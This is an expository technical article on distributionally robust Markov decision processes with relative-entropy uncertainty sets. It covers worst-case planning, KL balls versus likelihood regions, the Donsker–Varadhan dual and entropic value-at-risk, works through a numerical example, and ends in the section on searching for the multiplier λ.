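# Distributionally robust Markov decision processes with relative-entropy uncertainty sets

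## Planning when the transition model may be wrong

A Markov decision process is a mathematical model of repeated decisions with random outcomes. At each step, a system is in some state, a planner picks an action and collects a reward, and the system moves at random to its next state. Operations researchers and engineers use these models to route aircraft, manage stock and decide which customers should get a catalogue. The standard theory assumes that the probabilities of these moves are known, but in practice people estimate them from records or write them into a simulator, and they are at least slightly wrong.

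A distributionally robust Markov decision process accounts for possible errors in the estimated transition model. The planner chooses a set of transition models around the estimate and looks for the policy with the best worst-case performance over that set. Relative entropy, also called Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, is often used to limit how far these models can be from the estimate.

### The decision process and its value

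A state s describes everything about the system that bears on what happens next, and an action a is one of the choices open there. The transition probability P(s′|s,a) is the chance of landing in s′ after taking a in s. The reward r(s,a) is the immediate payoff. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes a reward that comes one step later count γ times as much. A policy π is a rule that assigns an action to each state, and its value function V^π(s) is the expected discounted sum of rewards from s onward for a planner who follows it. The best achievable value V satisfies the Bellman equation:

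V(s) = max_a [ r(s,a) + γ Σ_s′ P(s′|s,a) V(s′) ]

In words, the best value now is the immediate reward plus the discounted average of the best values at the next step, under the action that makes this total largest. If the problem has a last step, the planner solves the equation backwards from there. If there is no last step and γ is below 1, the planner can start from any guess at V and apply the right-hand side repeatedly, and the values converge.

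A simple example has one decision, no immediate reward and no discounting. A risky action leads to a state worth 10 with estimated probability 0.9 and to a state worth 0 with estimated probability 0.1. A safe action is worth 8 for certain. The estimated probabilities are called the nominal model, P0. A planner who trusts P0 values the risky action at 0.9 × 10 = 9 and chooses it over the safe one. If the probability of reaching the state worth 10 is below 0.8, the safe action is better.

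### Why maximising over estimates misleads

Suppose the 0.9 came from ten trials of the risky action, nine of which ended well. If the true chance of success were 0.7, nine or more successes in ten would still occur about 15% of the time, and the risky action would really be worth 7. Although a sample frequency is an unbiased estimate, choosing the action with the highest estimated value introduces a bias. An overestimate of the risky action leads the planner to choose it and get less than predicted on average, while a large enough underestimate leads the planner to choose the safe action, which is worth 8 whatever the error was. The estimated value of the chosen action is therefore too high on average.

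Mannor, Simester and colleagues (2007) give a simple example in *Bias and Variance Approximation in Value Function Estimates*. Two actions both have an average reward of zero, and the planner estimates each from n samples. Each estimate is unbiased, but the larger of the two is above zero on average. With independent samples of unit variance, its average is roughly 0.56/√n, or 0.11 for 25 samples. Smith and Winkler (2006) named the general effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. Anyone who picks the option with the highest unbiased but noisy estimate should expect the result to fall short of that estimate.

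Mannor and colleagues measured the effect in a real decision process, using about 164 million observations on 1.72 million customers of a mail-order clothing firm. They sorted customers into 64 states by how recently, how often and at what prices they had bought, and the two actions were to mail a catalogue or not. They computed the best policy from one part of the data and valued it twice, once with the model estimated from that part and once with a model estimated from the rest. With γ = 0.98 and 1% of the data (some 1.6 million observations), the first valuation exceeded the second by about 6.3% of the true optimal value of $33.59. For the firm's existing policy, which nobody had optimised against the sample, the bias from samples of that size was only about 0.4%, so most of the exaggeration came from optimising. With 20% of the data, the exaggeration for the optimised policy shrank to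 about 1.6%, and that policy still fell about 0.9% short of the optimum.

Those last two figures measure different failures, an inflated forecast and a wrong choice of policy. A fresh validation sample corrects the forecast but not the policy, which the planner has already chosen, and Mannor and colleagues doubted that any general procedure could fix that choice. Smith and Winkler proposed Bayesian methods, which moderate extreme estimates by combining each estimate with a prior distribution. Nilim and El Ghaoui (2003), in *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, objected that a Bayesian planner needs a complete prior over the whole transition matrix, which is hard to obtain in practice.

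A transition model can also be wrong for reasons other than sampling error. Petersen (2006), in *Minimax LQG Control*, a survey of one branch of robust control, lists several sources of error in engineering models, such as dynamics and nonlinearities that the modeller left out. Fitting the same simplified model to more data of the same kind may not remove these errors.

### The worst-case criterion

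The robust planner replaces the single model P0 with a set 𝒫 of models and solves

max_π min_{P ∈ 𝒫} V^π_P(s₀),

where V^π_P(s₀) is the value of policy π from the starting state s₀ when the transition model is P. The literature usually describes this as a game. In the version that Iyengar (2002), in *Robust dynamic programming*, sets out, the planner commits to a policy, and an opponent sees it and picks the model from 𝒫 that makes its value lowest. The usual name for this imagined opponent is nature.

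In the running example, suppose 𝒫 contains every model in which the chance of the good state lies between 0.75 and 0.95. In the worst case, that chance is 0.75 and the risky action is worth 7.5, so the planner chooses the safe action. If the range narrows to 0.85 to 0.95, the risky action is worth 8.5 in the worst case, and the planner chooses it again.

The robust criterion makes sense even if the planner doesn't believe the world is hostile, because it gives a guarantee. If the true model belongs to 𝒫, the chosen policy earns at least the robust value in expectation, since that value is the policy's minimum expected return over all models in 𝒫. But playing safe can lower the expected return. If 0.9 was correct, the planner who played safe gave up an expected gain of 1. The guarantee also no longer applies if the true model lies outside 𝒫, so the usefulness of the criterion depends mostly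 on how 𝒫 is chosen.

Solving the game directly would mean searching over whole policies and whole transition models at once. Dynamic programming avoids this when the set is rectangular, meaning that nature's choice at one state, action or time does not restrict its choices at others. The planner can then use the robust Bellman update, which puts a minimum where the ordinary equation has an average:

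V(s) = max_a [ r(s,a) + γ min_{p ∈ 𝒫(s,a)} Σ_s′ p(s′) V(s′) ]

Here 𝒫(s,a) is the set of next-state distributions that nature may choose from after action a in state s. Nilim and El Ghaoui (who minimise costs, whereas this formula maximises rewards) also showed that for such sets it makes no difference whether the planner or nature moves first. In the example, if nature moves first, it still does best to set the chance of the good state to 0.75, and the planner still chooses the safe action and gets 8.

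### Relative entropy

The interval from 0.75 to 0.95 was arbitrary, and with hundreds of possible next states a planner needs some principled way to say which distributions are close to the estimate. The relative entropy of a distribution P with respect to P0 is

D(P||P0) = Σ_i P(i) log( P(i) / P0(i) ).

With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. Each log ratio measures how strongly outcome i supports P over P0, so the sum is the average evidence per observation against P0 if P is true. Many observations are needed to distinguish the nominal model from one at a small relative entropy from it, so relative entropy is well suited to describing estimation error.

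Take P0 = (0.9, 0.1) from the running example and let P = (0.8, 0.2). Then

D(P||P0) = 0.8 log(0.8/0.9) + 0.2 log(0.2/0.1) = −0.0942 + 0.1386 = 0.0444 nats.

After ten trials from P, the log-likelihood ratio in favour of P averages 0.44, or odds of about 1.6 to 1, which is very weak evidence. After a hundred trials it averages 4.44, or about 85 to 1. The two actions tie at a probability of 0.8. A KL ball of radius δ is the set of all distributions Q with D(Q||P0) at most δ, so a ball of radius 0.0444 is just large enough to lower the risky action's worst-case value to 8. With any larger radius, the robust planner chooses the safe action.

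Relative entropy is never negative, and it is zero only when P and P0 agree. Petersen proves this from the inequality x log x ≥ x − 1, which holds for all x ≥ 0, with equality only at x = 1. Setting x = P(i)/P0(i), multiplying by P0(i) and summing over i turns the left side into D(P||P0) and the right side into 1 − 1 = 0. Relative entropy is infinite whenever P gives positive probability to an outcome that P0 rules out.

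It is not a distance in the ordinary sense, because the order of the arguments matters. Exchanging them in the example gives

D(P0||P) = 0.9 log(0.9/0.8) + 0.1 log(0.1/0.2) = 0.0367 nats.

That difference is modest, but it can be much larger. If P makes the good state certain, D(P||P0) is log(1/0.9), about 0.105, while D(P0||P) is infinite because P assigns zero probability to an outcome to which P0 assigns probability 0.1.

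For planning over time the most useful property is the chain rule. The probability of a path through the process is a product of one-step probabilities. The planner's own choice probabilities are the same under both models, so they cancel in the ratio, and the logarithm turns what remains into a sum. For two models with the same starting state,

D(path under P || path under P0) = Σ_t E_P[ D( P(·|s_t,a_t) || P0(·|s_t,a_t) ) ],

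where s_t and a_t are the state and action at step t. The total divergence of a path is the sum of the expected divergences of its steps. The expectation is under P, the altered model. Suppose the planner faces the risky gamble a second time, but only if the first one ends well, and nature uses 0.8 in place of 0.9 both times. The second gamble then occurs with probability 0.8, and the divergence of the whole path is 0.0444 + 0.8 × 0.0444 = 0.0799 nats. Distortions in states that the altered model seldom reaches add little to the total, however large they are locally (as long as they are finite). A planner can limit each step's divergence separately or limit the total for the path, and the two limits describe different opponents.

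### Origins

In *Markovian Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Probabilities*, Satia and Lave (1973) posed the max-min problem for finite processes with discounted rewards and solved it with a variant of policy iteration, which alternates between evaluating a policy and improving it. They also solved the optimistic max-max problem and used the two solutions to bound the expected return in a Bayesian version. Their uncertainty set was a polytope, a region defined by linear inequalities, such as upper and lower limits on each probability.

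Iyengar later complained that this line of work, up to a 2001 report by Bagnell, Ng and Schneider, gave no method for constructing the polytope, and that solving the robust problem took at least an order of magnitude more computation than ordinary dynamic programming. Nilim and El Ghaoui added that interval limits can describe statistical error very poorly and lead to very conservative policies. This happens because separate limits allow several probabilities to take their worst values at once, though such a joint error is much less likely than any one of the errors alone. The objection applies only when there are three or more outcomes, since with two a KL ball is itself an interval.

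Relative-entropy constraints came from control engineering. Petersen, James and Dupuis (2000), in *Minimax optimal control of stochastic uncertain systems with relative entropy constraints*, studied systems driven by random noise and limited the relative entropy between the nominal and perturbed noise distributions. In his survey, Petersen credits this paper with proposing the first such constraint for discrete-time systems over a finite horizon, and a 1999 paper by Ugrinovskii and Petersen with doing so for continuous time. The constraint extended an older practice of bounding the squared size of a disturbance. For standard Gaussian noise the link is exact, since shifting the mean by a vector m produces a relative entropy of half the squared length of m. The constraint applied to the noise over the whole horizon, whereas later work on finite decision processes set separate limits for each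 state and action. Petersen gives tractability as the constraint's main advantage, because it turns the worst-case problem into one of risk-sensitive control, for which engineers already had methods.

Two independent efforts introduced KL sets to finite decision processes at about the same time. Nilim and El Ghaoui's 2002 report on aircraft routing and their 2003 paper described uncertainty with sets based on relative entropy, with its arguments in either order, and showed that finding a robust plan then takes little more computation than finding an ordinary one. Iyengar's December 2002 report, published in 2005, arrived at similar sets, and he acknowledged that Nilim and El Ghaoui had obtained the computational results first. However, he criticized their 2002 report for stating a robust recursion without proving that it yields the robust value. His own paper proved this, explicitly assuming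 rectangularity, and covered countably infinite state sets.

Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005) gave the full version of their theory, which also allows nonconvex sets, in *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices*. In their path-planning example, the robust strategy had a much better worst-case expected travel time than the classical one. This is expected, since the robust strategy optimises that quantity. More usefully for a practitioner, the improvement held even when they made only a crude guess at the level of uncertainty.

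## Choosing the set of transition models

A KL ball around the nominal model P0 limits D(P||P0) for each transition model P in the set. Swapping the arguments gives the likelihood region, which contains every P with D(P0||P) ≤ δ. Nilim and El Ghaoui describe both sets for a single row of the transition matrix, which is the next-state distribution after one action in one state.

The choice between the KL ball and the likelihood region hardly matters when δ is small. In the running example, a radius of 0.001 lowers the risky action's worst-case value from 9 to 8.86 under either set. At δ = 0.1, the lowest chance of the good state is about 0.743 in the KL ball and 0.718 in the likelihood region, so the risky action's worst-case values are 7.43 and 7.18. The planner chooses the safe action in both cases. The difference between the worst-case values can be far larger when some outcomes have a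 nominal probability at or near zero.

### Where the likelihood region comes from

Suppose the planner has tried an action n times and successor i followed in a fraction f_i of the trials. The log-likelihood of this record under a distribution P is n Σ_i f_i log P(i). It is largest at P = f and lower by exactly n·D(f||P) at any other P. With f as the nominal model, the likelihood region of radius δ therefore contains the distributions whose log-likelihood is within nδ of the maximum. After ten trials, the region of radius 0.1 contains every distribution under which the record is at least exp(−1), or about 37%, as likely as it is under f.

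Nilim and El Ghaoui start from a region of this kind for a whole transition matrix and then project it onto each row. The projection lets any one row deviate by the full amount allowed for the whole matrix.

They also give a variant that uses a Dirichlet prior, with density proportional to Π_i P(i)^(α_i − 1). The prior shifts the centre of the region by adding α_i − 1 to the count of each successor i. (Their formula adds it to the frequency, but Bayes' rule adds it to the count.) Setting every α_i to 2 adds one imaginary observation of each successor. The record of nine good outcomes and one bad then becomes ten and two, and the nominal chance of the good state drops from 0.9 to 0.833. A successor that never occurred in the data also gets a positive nominal probability.

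The KL ball has a weaker link to the data. Iyengar points out that the maximum-likelihood estimate minimises D(f||P), but he builds his confidence set from D(P||f), which swaps the arguments. He justifies this with a large-sample result that if P is the true distribution, 2n·D(P||f) approaches a chi-square distribution as n grows. 2n·D(f||P) has the same limit because the two divergences agree to second order when P and f are close. With few samples, the approximation can fail. If a successor has a true probability of 5%, it will be absent from ten samples about 60% of the time. When that happens, D(P||f) is infinite, so no KL ball around f contains P, however large its radius.

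### Successors that the nominal model rules out

If P gives positive probability to a successor state that has zero probability under P0, then D(P||P0) is infinite. A KL ball around P0 therefore excludes every such P, however large its radius δ is.

In the likelihood region, a successor with P0(i) = 0 adds nothing to D(P0||P), whatever P(i) is. Nature pays only for taking the probability away from other successors. Let m be the total probability that P gives to successors with nominal probability zero. The logarithm is concave, so Jensen's inequality gives

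−D(P0||P) = Σ_i P0(i) log( P(i)/P0(i) ) ≤ log Σ_i P(i) = log(1 − m),

where the sums run over successors with positive nominal probability. Hence D(P0||P) ≥ −log(1 − m), and every model in the region satisfies

m ≤ 1 − exp(−δ).

Nature can reach this bound by multiplying every nominal probability by exp(−δ) and moving the remaining probability to successor states that have zero nominal probability. At δ = 0.1, it can move 9.5% of the total probability.

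If the running example gains a third successor, a crash worth −100 with nominal probability zero, the risky action's worst-case value over the KL ball stays at 7.43. Over the likelihood region, it falls from 7.18 to −1.41 because the worst-case model gives the crash a probability of about 9.5%.

However, the KL ball is the more pessimistic of the two sets when the reward depends on a rare success. In a KL ball of moderate size, nature can reduce an outcome's probability to zero, whereas in the likelihood region every outcome with positive nominal probability keeps a positive probability. Consider a gamble that pays 10 with nominal probability 0.1 and otherwise pays nothing, so that its nominal value is 1. At δ = 0.1, its worst-case value is about 0.01 in the KL ball and 0.17 in the likelihood region.

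### Other measures of distance

Three other sets are common in robust optimisation. A total-variation ball limits the total probability moved from some successors to others. A chi-square ball limits the sum of the squared changes in probability, each divided by its nominal probability. A Wasserstein ball limits how far probability must move in total to turn P0 into P, with each amount moved from state i to state j multiplied by the distance d(i,j). In the table, n is the number of possible successors.

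| Set | Constraint | Can nature use unseen successors? | Does distance between states count? | Inner minimisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL ball | D(P\|\|P0) ≤ δ | No | No | Search over one number, about n operations per trial value |
| Likelihood region | D(P0\|\|P) ≤ δ | Yes, up to 1 − exp(−δ) | No | Search over one number, about n operations per trial value |
| Total variation | ½ Σ \|P − P0\| ≤ ε | Yes, up to ε | No | Sort successors by value, then move probability ε from the best to the worst |
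| Chi-square | Σ (P − P0)²/P0 ≤ ε | No | No | Closed formula for small ε, otherwise a search over one number |
| Wasserstein | Transport cost ≤ ε | Yes, nearby ones most cheaply | Yes | Linear program with up to n² variables, or a search with about n² operations per trial value |

There is little computational reason to prefer one of the first four sets, since each takes only slightly more work than an ordinary average. (The next section derives the search used for the KL ball.) Wasserstein sets take more computation when there are many states, because the worst-case calculation involves every pair of states.

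Total variation and relative entropy differ most in how they treat rare events. Raising a probability from 0.5 to 0.55 and raising one from 0.001 to 0.051 are the same change in total variation. In relative entropy, the first change is 0.005 nats and the second is about 0.15, thirty times as much, because data would reveal the second far sooner. Relative entropy therefore describes sampling error better. But a planner who fears that the model omits a failure may not want so large a penalty on raising the probability of a rare event. Total variation is also a loose substitute for a relative-entropy set. By Pinsker's inequality, a total-variation ball of radius √(δ/2) contains both relative-entropy sets of radius δ. At δ = 0.1 that radius is 0.22, and the risky action's worst-case value drops to 6.76.

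The chi-square ball is close to a relative-entropy set when both are small. *From Data to Decisions* (Van Parys, Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn, 2017) shows that for small δ the likelihood region lowers the expected value by approximately √(2δ) times the standard deviation of the outcome, if every outcome has appeared in the data. The standard deviation in the running example is 3, so at δ = 0.1 the approximation gives 9 − 0.447 × 3 = 7.66. The exact figure is 7.18, so the approximation is already inaccurate at this radius.

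Only the Wasserstein set accounts for how far apart the states are. Suppose a shop's records show nights that ended with 41 or 43 items in stock but none that ended with 42. A KL ball around these frequencies rules out 42. The likelihood region allows some probability on 42, but it allows just as much on 4,000. A Wasserstein ball allows much more on 42 than on 4,000, which is closer to what a shopkeeper would believe. But this requires a sensible distance between states, and many decision processes have states such as "machine broken" and "order cancelled" for which nobody has one.

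### The large-deviations argument

There is also a theoretical argument for preferring relative entropy to all these alternatives. Van Parys and colleagues asked how best to predict a decision's expected value from n independent samples, without assuming that the prediction must be a worst case over some set. (They minimise costs, but the argument is given here for values.) They say a prediction disappoints when the true expected value is lower than the predicted one. For a fixed decision, the sample average disappoints about half the time, even as n grows. They require the probability of disappointment to fall at least as fast as exp(−rn), for a chosen rate r, whatever the true distribution is. They then look for the least pessimistic predictor that meets this requirement.

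The answer follows from Sanov's theorem, which describes how quickly unrepresentative samples become improbable as the sample grows. If the true distribution is P, any particular sequence of n samples with frequencies f has probability exp(n Σ f_i log P(i)), and there are roughly exp(−n Σ f_i log f_i) such sequences. The probability of observing frequencies f is the product of the two, which is about exp(−n·D(f||P)).

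Let the prediction be the worst expected value over all P with D(f||P) ≤ r. Disappointment is then possible only if the true P lies outside this region. By Sanov's theorem, the probability that this happens falls at least as fast as exp(−rn), so the predictor meets the requirement.

No other predictor that meets the requirement can be more optimistic at any f. If one were, some P with D(f||P) strictly below r would have a true value lower than the prediction. By continuity, the prediction would also be too high at all frequencies close to f. Under P, the probability of such frequencies falls more slowly than exp(−rn), so the predictor would violate the requirement.

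This divergence takes the observed frequencies as its first argument, so the reasoning supports the likelihood region rather than the KL ball. Suppose every trial of the risky action so far has succeeded. The KL ball around f = (1, 0) then contains only f, whatever its radius, and the prediction is 10. But if the true chance of success is 0.95, a run of n successes, which produces this overestimate, has probability 0.95ⁿ, or exp(−0.051n). This decays more slowly than the required exp(−0.1n). The likelihood region with r = 0.1 gives a prediction of 9.05. Van Parys and colleagues observe that most earlier work on relative-entropy sets in robust optimisation used the KL ball, and object that it can exclude many models that could have produced the data.

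The theorem assumes independent samples, finitely many outcomes and predictions that vary continuously with the observed frequencies. Its result is for the limit of many samples, but the paper also bounds the probability of disappointment for a finite number of samples n by (n + 1)^d exp(−rn), where d is the number of outcomes. With two outcomes and r = 0.1, this bound is above 1, and therefore useless, for 10 samples, 0.46 for 100 and below 0.0001 for 200.

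Sutter, Van Parys and Kuhn (2020), in *A General Framework for Optimal Data-Driven Optimization*, prove a similar theorem for data from finite Markov chains and some other dependent processes. This matters for decision processes because their data often come from one long trajectory. The optimal set is again a ball around a summary of the data, but distance is measured by the rate at which unrepresentative summaries become improbable under that process as the data accumulate. For independent samples with finitely many outcomes, this rate is D(f||P).

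They also tested the theory on a newsvendor who buys papers at 5, sells them at 7 and must guess demand. For any given rate of decay in disappointment, the likelihood region gave less pessimistic predictions than a Wasserstein ball, a set based on the first four moments, or a constant margin added to the sample average. By the theorem, no method can beat the likelihood region on these two criteria, so the experiment mainly shows how much more pessimistic the alternatives are.

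How much weight the result deserves depends on whether one accepts the criterion, which ranks methods by their predictions, subject to a limit on disappointment, and not by how well the chosen decisions turn out. Sutter and colleagues say they would prefer a method whose decisions have the lowest true cost under every possible distribution, but they think such a method probably doesn't exist.

A fixed r also keeps the planner cautious however much data arrives. If the true chance of success is 0.9, the predicted value of the risky action settles at 7.18, so the planner keeps choosing the safe action, which is actually worth 1 less than the risky one. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) notes this lack of consistency and credits Bennouna and Van Parys with a remedy from 2021, which is to require a slower decay in disappointment so that the radius can shrink as the data accumulate.

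### Simulators and tables of counts

When the nominal model is a simulator, there are often no recorded transition counts, so neither the likelihood argument nor the large-deviations argument applies directly. Transitions that have zero probability in the simulator may well be impossible. For example, a robot can't cross a room in one time step, and a warehouse can't ship stock that it doesn't have. The KL ball keeps these probabilities at zero, while the likelihood region allows them to be positive. Because every model in the KL ball is a reweighting of the nominal model, a planner can also estimate the worst case from samples that the simulator generates.

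A KL ball of any size gives no protection against a failure that the programmer forgot to include in the simulator. The remedy is to add it with a small probability. If the crash in the example gets a nominal probability of 0.001, taken from the good state's probability, then with a KL ball of radius 0.1 its probability rises to about 3.6% in the worst case, and the risky action's worst-case value falls from 7.43 to 4.76.

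A zero in a table of counts may only mean that the planner hasn't seen that transition yet, so the likelihood region is the natural choice, and the large-deviations result supports it. But without a list of possible successors, nature can send 9.5% of the probability at every step to the worst state in the problem, which gives a 63% chance of landing there at least once in ten steps. The planner should therefore exclude transitions known to be impossible before computing the worst case.

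A KL ball can also work with counts if a Dirichlet prior first gives unseen outcomes positive probability. Nilim and El Ghaoui require a strictly positive reference distribution for their version of the KL ball, which raw counts often don't provide. The result then depends heavily on the strength of the prior. With nine good outcomes, one bad outcome and no crashes, setting every α_i to 2 gives the crash a nominal probability of 1/13, and the risky action's value is already zero under the nominal model. Setting every α_i to 1.01 gives the crash a probability of about 0.001, and the KL ball's worst case is then about 4.75. Ten trials are too few to determine which prior is right, so the planner needs other evidence about how often crashes happen.

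## Computing the worst expected value in a KL ball

With a KL ball around P0, here the nominal next-state distribution for one state and action, every robust Bellman update requires the planner to

minimise E_P[V] = Σ_i P(i) V(i) subject to D(P||P0) ≤ δ,

where V(i) is the value of next state i. (If the reward depends on where the system lands, the planner adds it to V(i).) Nilim and El Ghaoui call this the inner problem. It has as many unknowns as there are possible next states, and the planner faces it again for every state, every action and every sweep of value iteration. A test problem of Iyengar's has 500 states and ten actions and takes about 150 sweeps, which makes some 750,000 minimisations. Fortunately, each one reduces to a search for a single number.

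### The Donsker–Varadhan formula

It helps to solve an easier problem first. Suppose nature may choose any distribution, but pays a price λ > 0 for every nat of divergence from P0. The Donsker–Varadhan variational formula gives the lowest total that nature can reach:

min_P { E_P[V] + λ D(P||P0) } = −λ log E_P0[ exp(−V/λ) ].

For finitely many outcomes the proof takes a few lines. Let Z = E_P0[exp(−V/λ)], and define a new distribution by

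P_λ(i) = P0(i) exp(−V(i)/λ) / Z.

This is exponential tilting. It multiplies each nominal probability by a factor that is larger for worse outcomes, and dividing by Z makes the results sum to 1. Now take any P with finite divergence from P0. For each outcome with positive probability under P,

log( P(i)/P0(i) ) = log( P(i)/P_λ(i) ) + log( P_λ(i)/P0(i) ) = log( P(i)/P_λ(i) ) − V(i)/λ − log Z.

Averaging both sides under P, multiplying by λ and moving the term in V to the left gives

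E_P[V] + λ D(P||P0) = λ D(P||P_λ) − λ log Z.

The last term doesn't depend on P, and D(P||P_λ) is nonnegative and zero only at P = P_λ. So the left side is smallest at P_λ, where it equals −λ log Z.

In the running example with λ = 10, nature raises the probability of the bad outcome from 0.1 to 0.232. This lowers the risky action's expected value from 9 to 7.68 and adds a relative-entropy penalty of 0.73, for a total of 8.41. Any other distribution gives a higher total.

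### From a price to a limit

In a KL ball, nature pays nothing for divergence but may not use more than δ nats of it. The claim is that

min { E_P[V] : D(P||P0) ≤ δ } = max_{λ ≥ 0} { −λ log E_P0[ exp(−V/λ) ] − λδ }.

Call the expression in braces on the right g(λ). One half of the claim is that g(λ) never exceeds the minimum on the left. For any P in the ball, D(P||P0) − δ is zero or negative, so for any λ > 0

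E_P[V] ≥ E_P[V] + λ( D(P||P0) − δ ) ≥ −λ log E_P0[ exp(−V/λ) ] − λδ = g(λ),

where the second inequality is the Donsker–Varadhan formula.

It remains to show that the lower bound g(λ) is attained for some λ. Suppose that, for some λ, the tilted distribution P_λ has a divergence of exactly δ. Then P_λ is in the ball. By the Donsker–Varadhan formula, E_{P_λ}[V] + λδ = −λ log Z, so E_{P_λ}[V] = g(λ). Since no distribution in the ball has an expected value below g(λ), P_λ attains the worst expected value.

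Exactly one such λ exists for every radius between 0 and log(1/p), where p is the nominal probability of the worst outcome (or the total for several outcomes that tie). When λ is very large, the factors exp(−V/λ) are all close to 1, so P_λ is close to P0 and the divergence D(P_λ||P0) is close to 0. The derivative of the divergence with respect to 1/λ is 1/λ times the variance of V under P_λ, which is positive unless all outcomes have the same value. The divergence therefore rises continuously as λ falls. As λ approaches zero, P_λ concentrates on the worst outcome and the divergence approaches log(1/p).

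Iyengar reaches the formula by a different route. He attaches a multiplier to the constraint and sets the derivative with respect to each P(i) to zero, which produces the exponential form directly. (Two lines of his proof lack the minus sign in the exponent, but the result he states is correct.)

### The running example

At δ = 0.1, the solution is λ ≈ 8.81. The bad outcome's probability rises from 0.1 to about 0.257. This gives the worst-case value of 7.43 from the previous section, which is below the safe action's value of 8. The next table shows the same calculation for other radii. Its last column gives a small-radius approximation, the nominal mean minus √(2δ · variance).

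| Radius δ | Multiplier λ | Probability of the bad outcome | Worst-case value | Approximation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 69.7 | 0.114 | 8.86 | 8.87 |
| 0.01 | 23.7 | 0.145 | 8.55 | 8.58 |
| 0.0444 | 12.3 | 0.200 | 8.00 | 8.11 |
| 0.1 | 8.81 | 0.257 | 7.43 | 7.66 |
| 0.5 | 4.59 | 0.495 | 5.05 | 6.00 |
| 1 | 3.34 | 0.689 | 3.11 | 4.76 |
| 2 | 1.94 | 0.951 | 0.49 | 3.00 |
| 2.303 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2.56 |

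The two actions tie at δ ≈ 0.0444, as before.

The multiplier λ measures how fast the worst-case value falls as the ball grows. At δ = 0.1, increasing the radius by 0.01 nats lowers the value by about 0.01λ, or 0.088. Near δ = 0 the multiplier is very large, so the first small allowance for error lowers the worst-case value the most per nat.

λ depends on the radius, the nominal probabilities and the values of the next states, so the planner has to solve for it at every state and action rather than choose it. Suppose again that the risky action can also lead to a crash worth −100, with nominal probability 0.001 taken from the good outcome. At the same radius of 0.1, λ rises from 8.81 to 30.1. The tilt now multiplies the crash's probability by about 36, the good outcome's by 0.93 and the bad outcome's by 1.29, compared with 2.57 without the crash. Nature uses most of the allowed divergence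 on the crash, because moving probability there lowers the expected value far more. If the planner used a fixed penalty on divergence instead, λ would not adjust in this way.

### When the worst outcome becomes certain

If δ is at least log(1/p), no positive λ gives a tilted distribution with a divergence of δ. The ball then contains the distribution that puts all its probability on the worst outcome, and no distribution in the ball has a lower expected value. The maximum of g is at λ = 0, where g(0) is the limit of g as λ goes to 0, the lowest value among the outcomes with positive nominal probability. In the running example, this happens when δ is at least log(1/0.1) = 2.303 nats.

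Beyond this radius, all that matters about the nominal probabilities is which of them are zero. A planner with δ = 2.5 would value the risky action at 0 whether the nominal chance of failure was 0.1 or 0.4.

The threshold varies widely across actions. For a gamble that pays 10 with probability 0.1 and nothing otherwise, the worst outcome has nominal probability 0.9, so the threshold is only log(1/0.9) ≈ 0.105. For an action whose worst outcome has nominal probability 0.001, it is about 6.9. A planner who uses the same radius for every action may therefore be only mildly cautious about one action while treating the worst outcome of another as certain.

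Let p_min be the smallest non-zero transition probability in the whole nominal model. Once δ reaches log(1/p_min), every state-action pair has passed its threshold. *Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets* (Wang, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) proves that the decision process then becomes a worst-path problem. The planner looks for the policy whose worst possible path under the nominal model has the best return, however improbable that path is.

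### The small-radius approximation

When δ is small, λ is large and the exponent V/λ is small. Write μ for the nominal mean of V and σ² for its variance. Expanding the logarithm to second order gives

g(λ) ≈ μ − σ²/(2λ) − λδ.

The right side is largest at λ = σ/√(2δ), where it equals μ − σ√(2δ). This is the same first approximation as for the likelihood region.

In the running example, where σ = 3, the approximation is 0.23 too high at δ = 0.1. The approximate worst expected value of the risky action stays above 8 until δ = 0.0556, but the exact value falls to 8 at δ = 0.0444. For any radius between these two, a planner using the approximation would choose the risky action when the robust criterion rejects it.

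The next term in the expansion is κδ/(3σ²), where κ is the third central moment, E_P0[(V − μ)³]. Here κ = −72, so the correction is −0.27 and the approximation becomes 7.39. The sign of κ shows which way the simple formula errs. If bad outcomes are rare and severe, κ is negative and the formula is too optimistic. In the version with the crash, it gives 6.85, but the exact answer is 4.76. If good outcomes are rare and large, the formula is too pessimistic. For the gamble that pays 10 with probability 0.1, it gives −0.34, which is below the worst possible outcome.

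Iyengar proposes a related shortcut that replaces the KL ball of radius δ with a chi-square ball of the same radius. As long as the worst case reduces no probability to zero, the worst-case value is μ − √δ·σ, without the factor of √2. He calls the substitute conservative, which is misleading because D(P||P0) is never larger than the chi-square distance, so the chi-square ball lies inside the KL ball and gives nature fewer distributions to choose from. At δ = 0.1 the risky action is worth 8.05 under the chi-square ball, and the planner chooses it, but would reject it under the KL ball of the same radius. A chi-square radius of 2δ matches the KL ball much better when δ is small.

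### Entropic value-at-risk

The same formula appears in finance. Amir Ahmadi-Javid introduced the entropic value-at-risk in 2012 as a way to summarise a random loss in one number. For gains, as Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, defines it, the entropic value-at-risk of V at level α, between 0 and 1, is

EVaR_α(V) = sup_{λ > 0} { −λ log E_P0[ exp(−V/λ) ] + λ log α }.

With α = exp(−δ), this is the worst expected value over the KL ball of radius δ. A radius of 0.1 corresponds to α = 0.905, and a radius of 2.303 to α = 0.1.

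The level has a meaning of its own. By Markov's inequality, for any number v and any λ > 0,

P0(V ≤ v) ≤ exp(v/λ) E_P0[ exp(−V/λ) ].

Setting the right side equal to α and solving for v gives the expression inside the supremum. The entropic value-at-risk is thus the highest threshold v for which a bound of this kind guarantees that the nominal probability of V ≤ v is at most α. In the running example with δ = 2, α is 0.135 and the threshold is 0.49. The actual nominal probability of V ≤ 0.49 is 0.1.

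The more familiar conditional value-at-risk is the average over the worst fraction α of outcomes. It is also the worst expected value over all distributions that multiply no nominal probability by more than 1/α. Any such distribution has a divergence of at most log(1/α) from P0, so this set lies inside the KL ball, and the entropic value-at-risk is never higher than the conditional value-at-risk. At level 0.905, the conditional value-at-risk of the risky action is 8.89, while its entropic value-at-risk is 7.43. Reading "level 0.905" as an average over the worst 90.5% of outcomes would therefore badly underestimate how cautious the KL ball is.

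Delbaen (2015), in *Remark on the Paper "Entropic Value-at-Risk"*, notes that the measure is coherent, so multiplying all values by a positive constant, or adding a constant to them, does the same to the result. Expressing every reward in cents instead of dollars therefore leaves the robust plan unchanged. The multiplier λ also grows by a factor of 100, because the planner solves for it again.

### Searching for λ

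The slope of g has a simple form:

g′(λ) = D(P_λ||P0) − δ.

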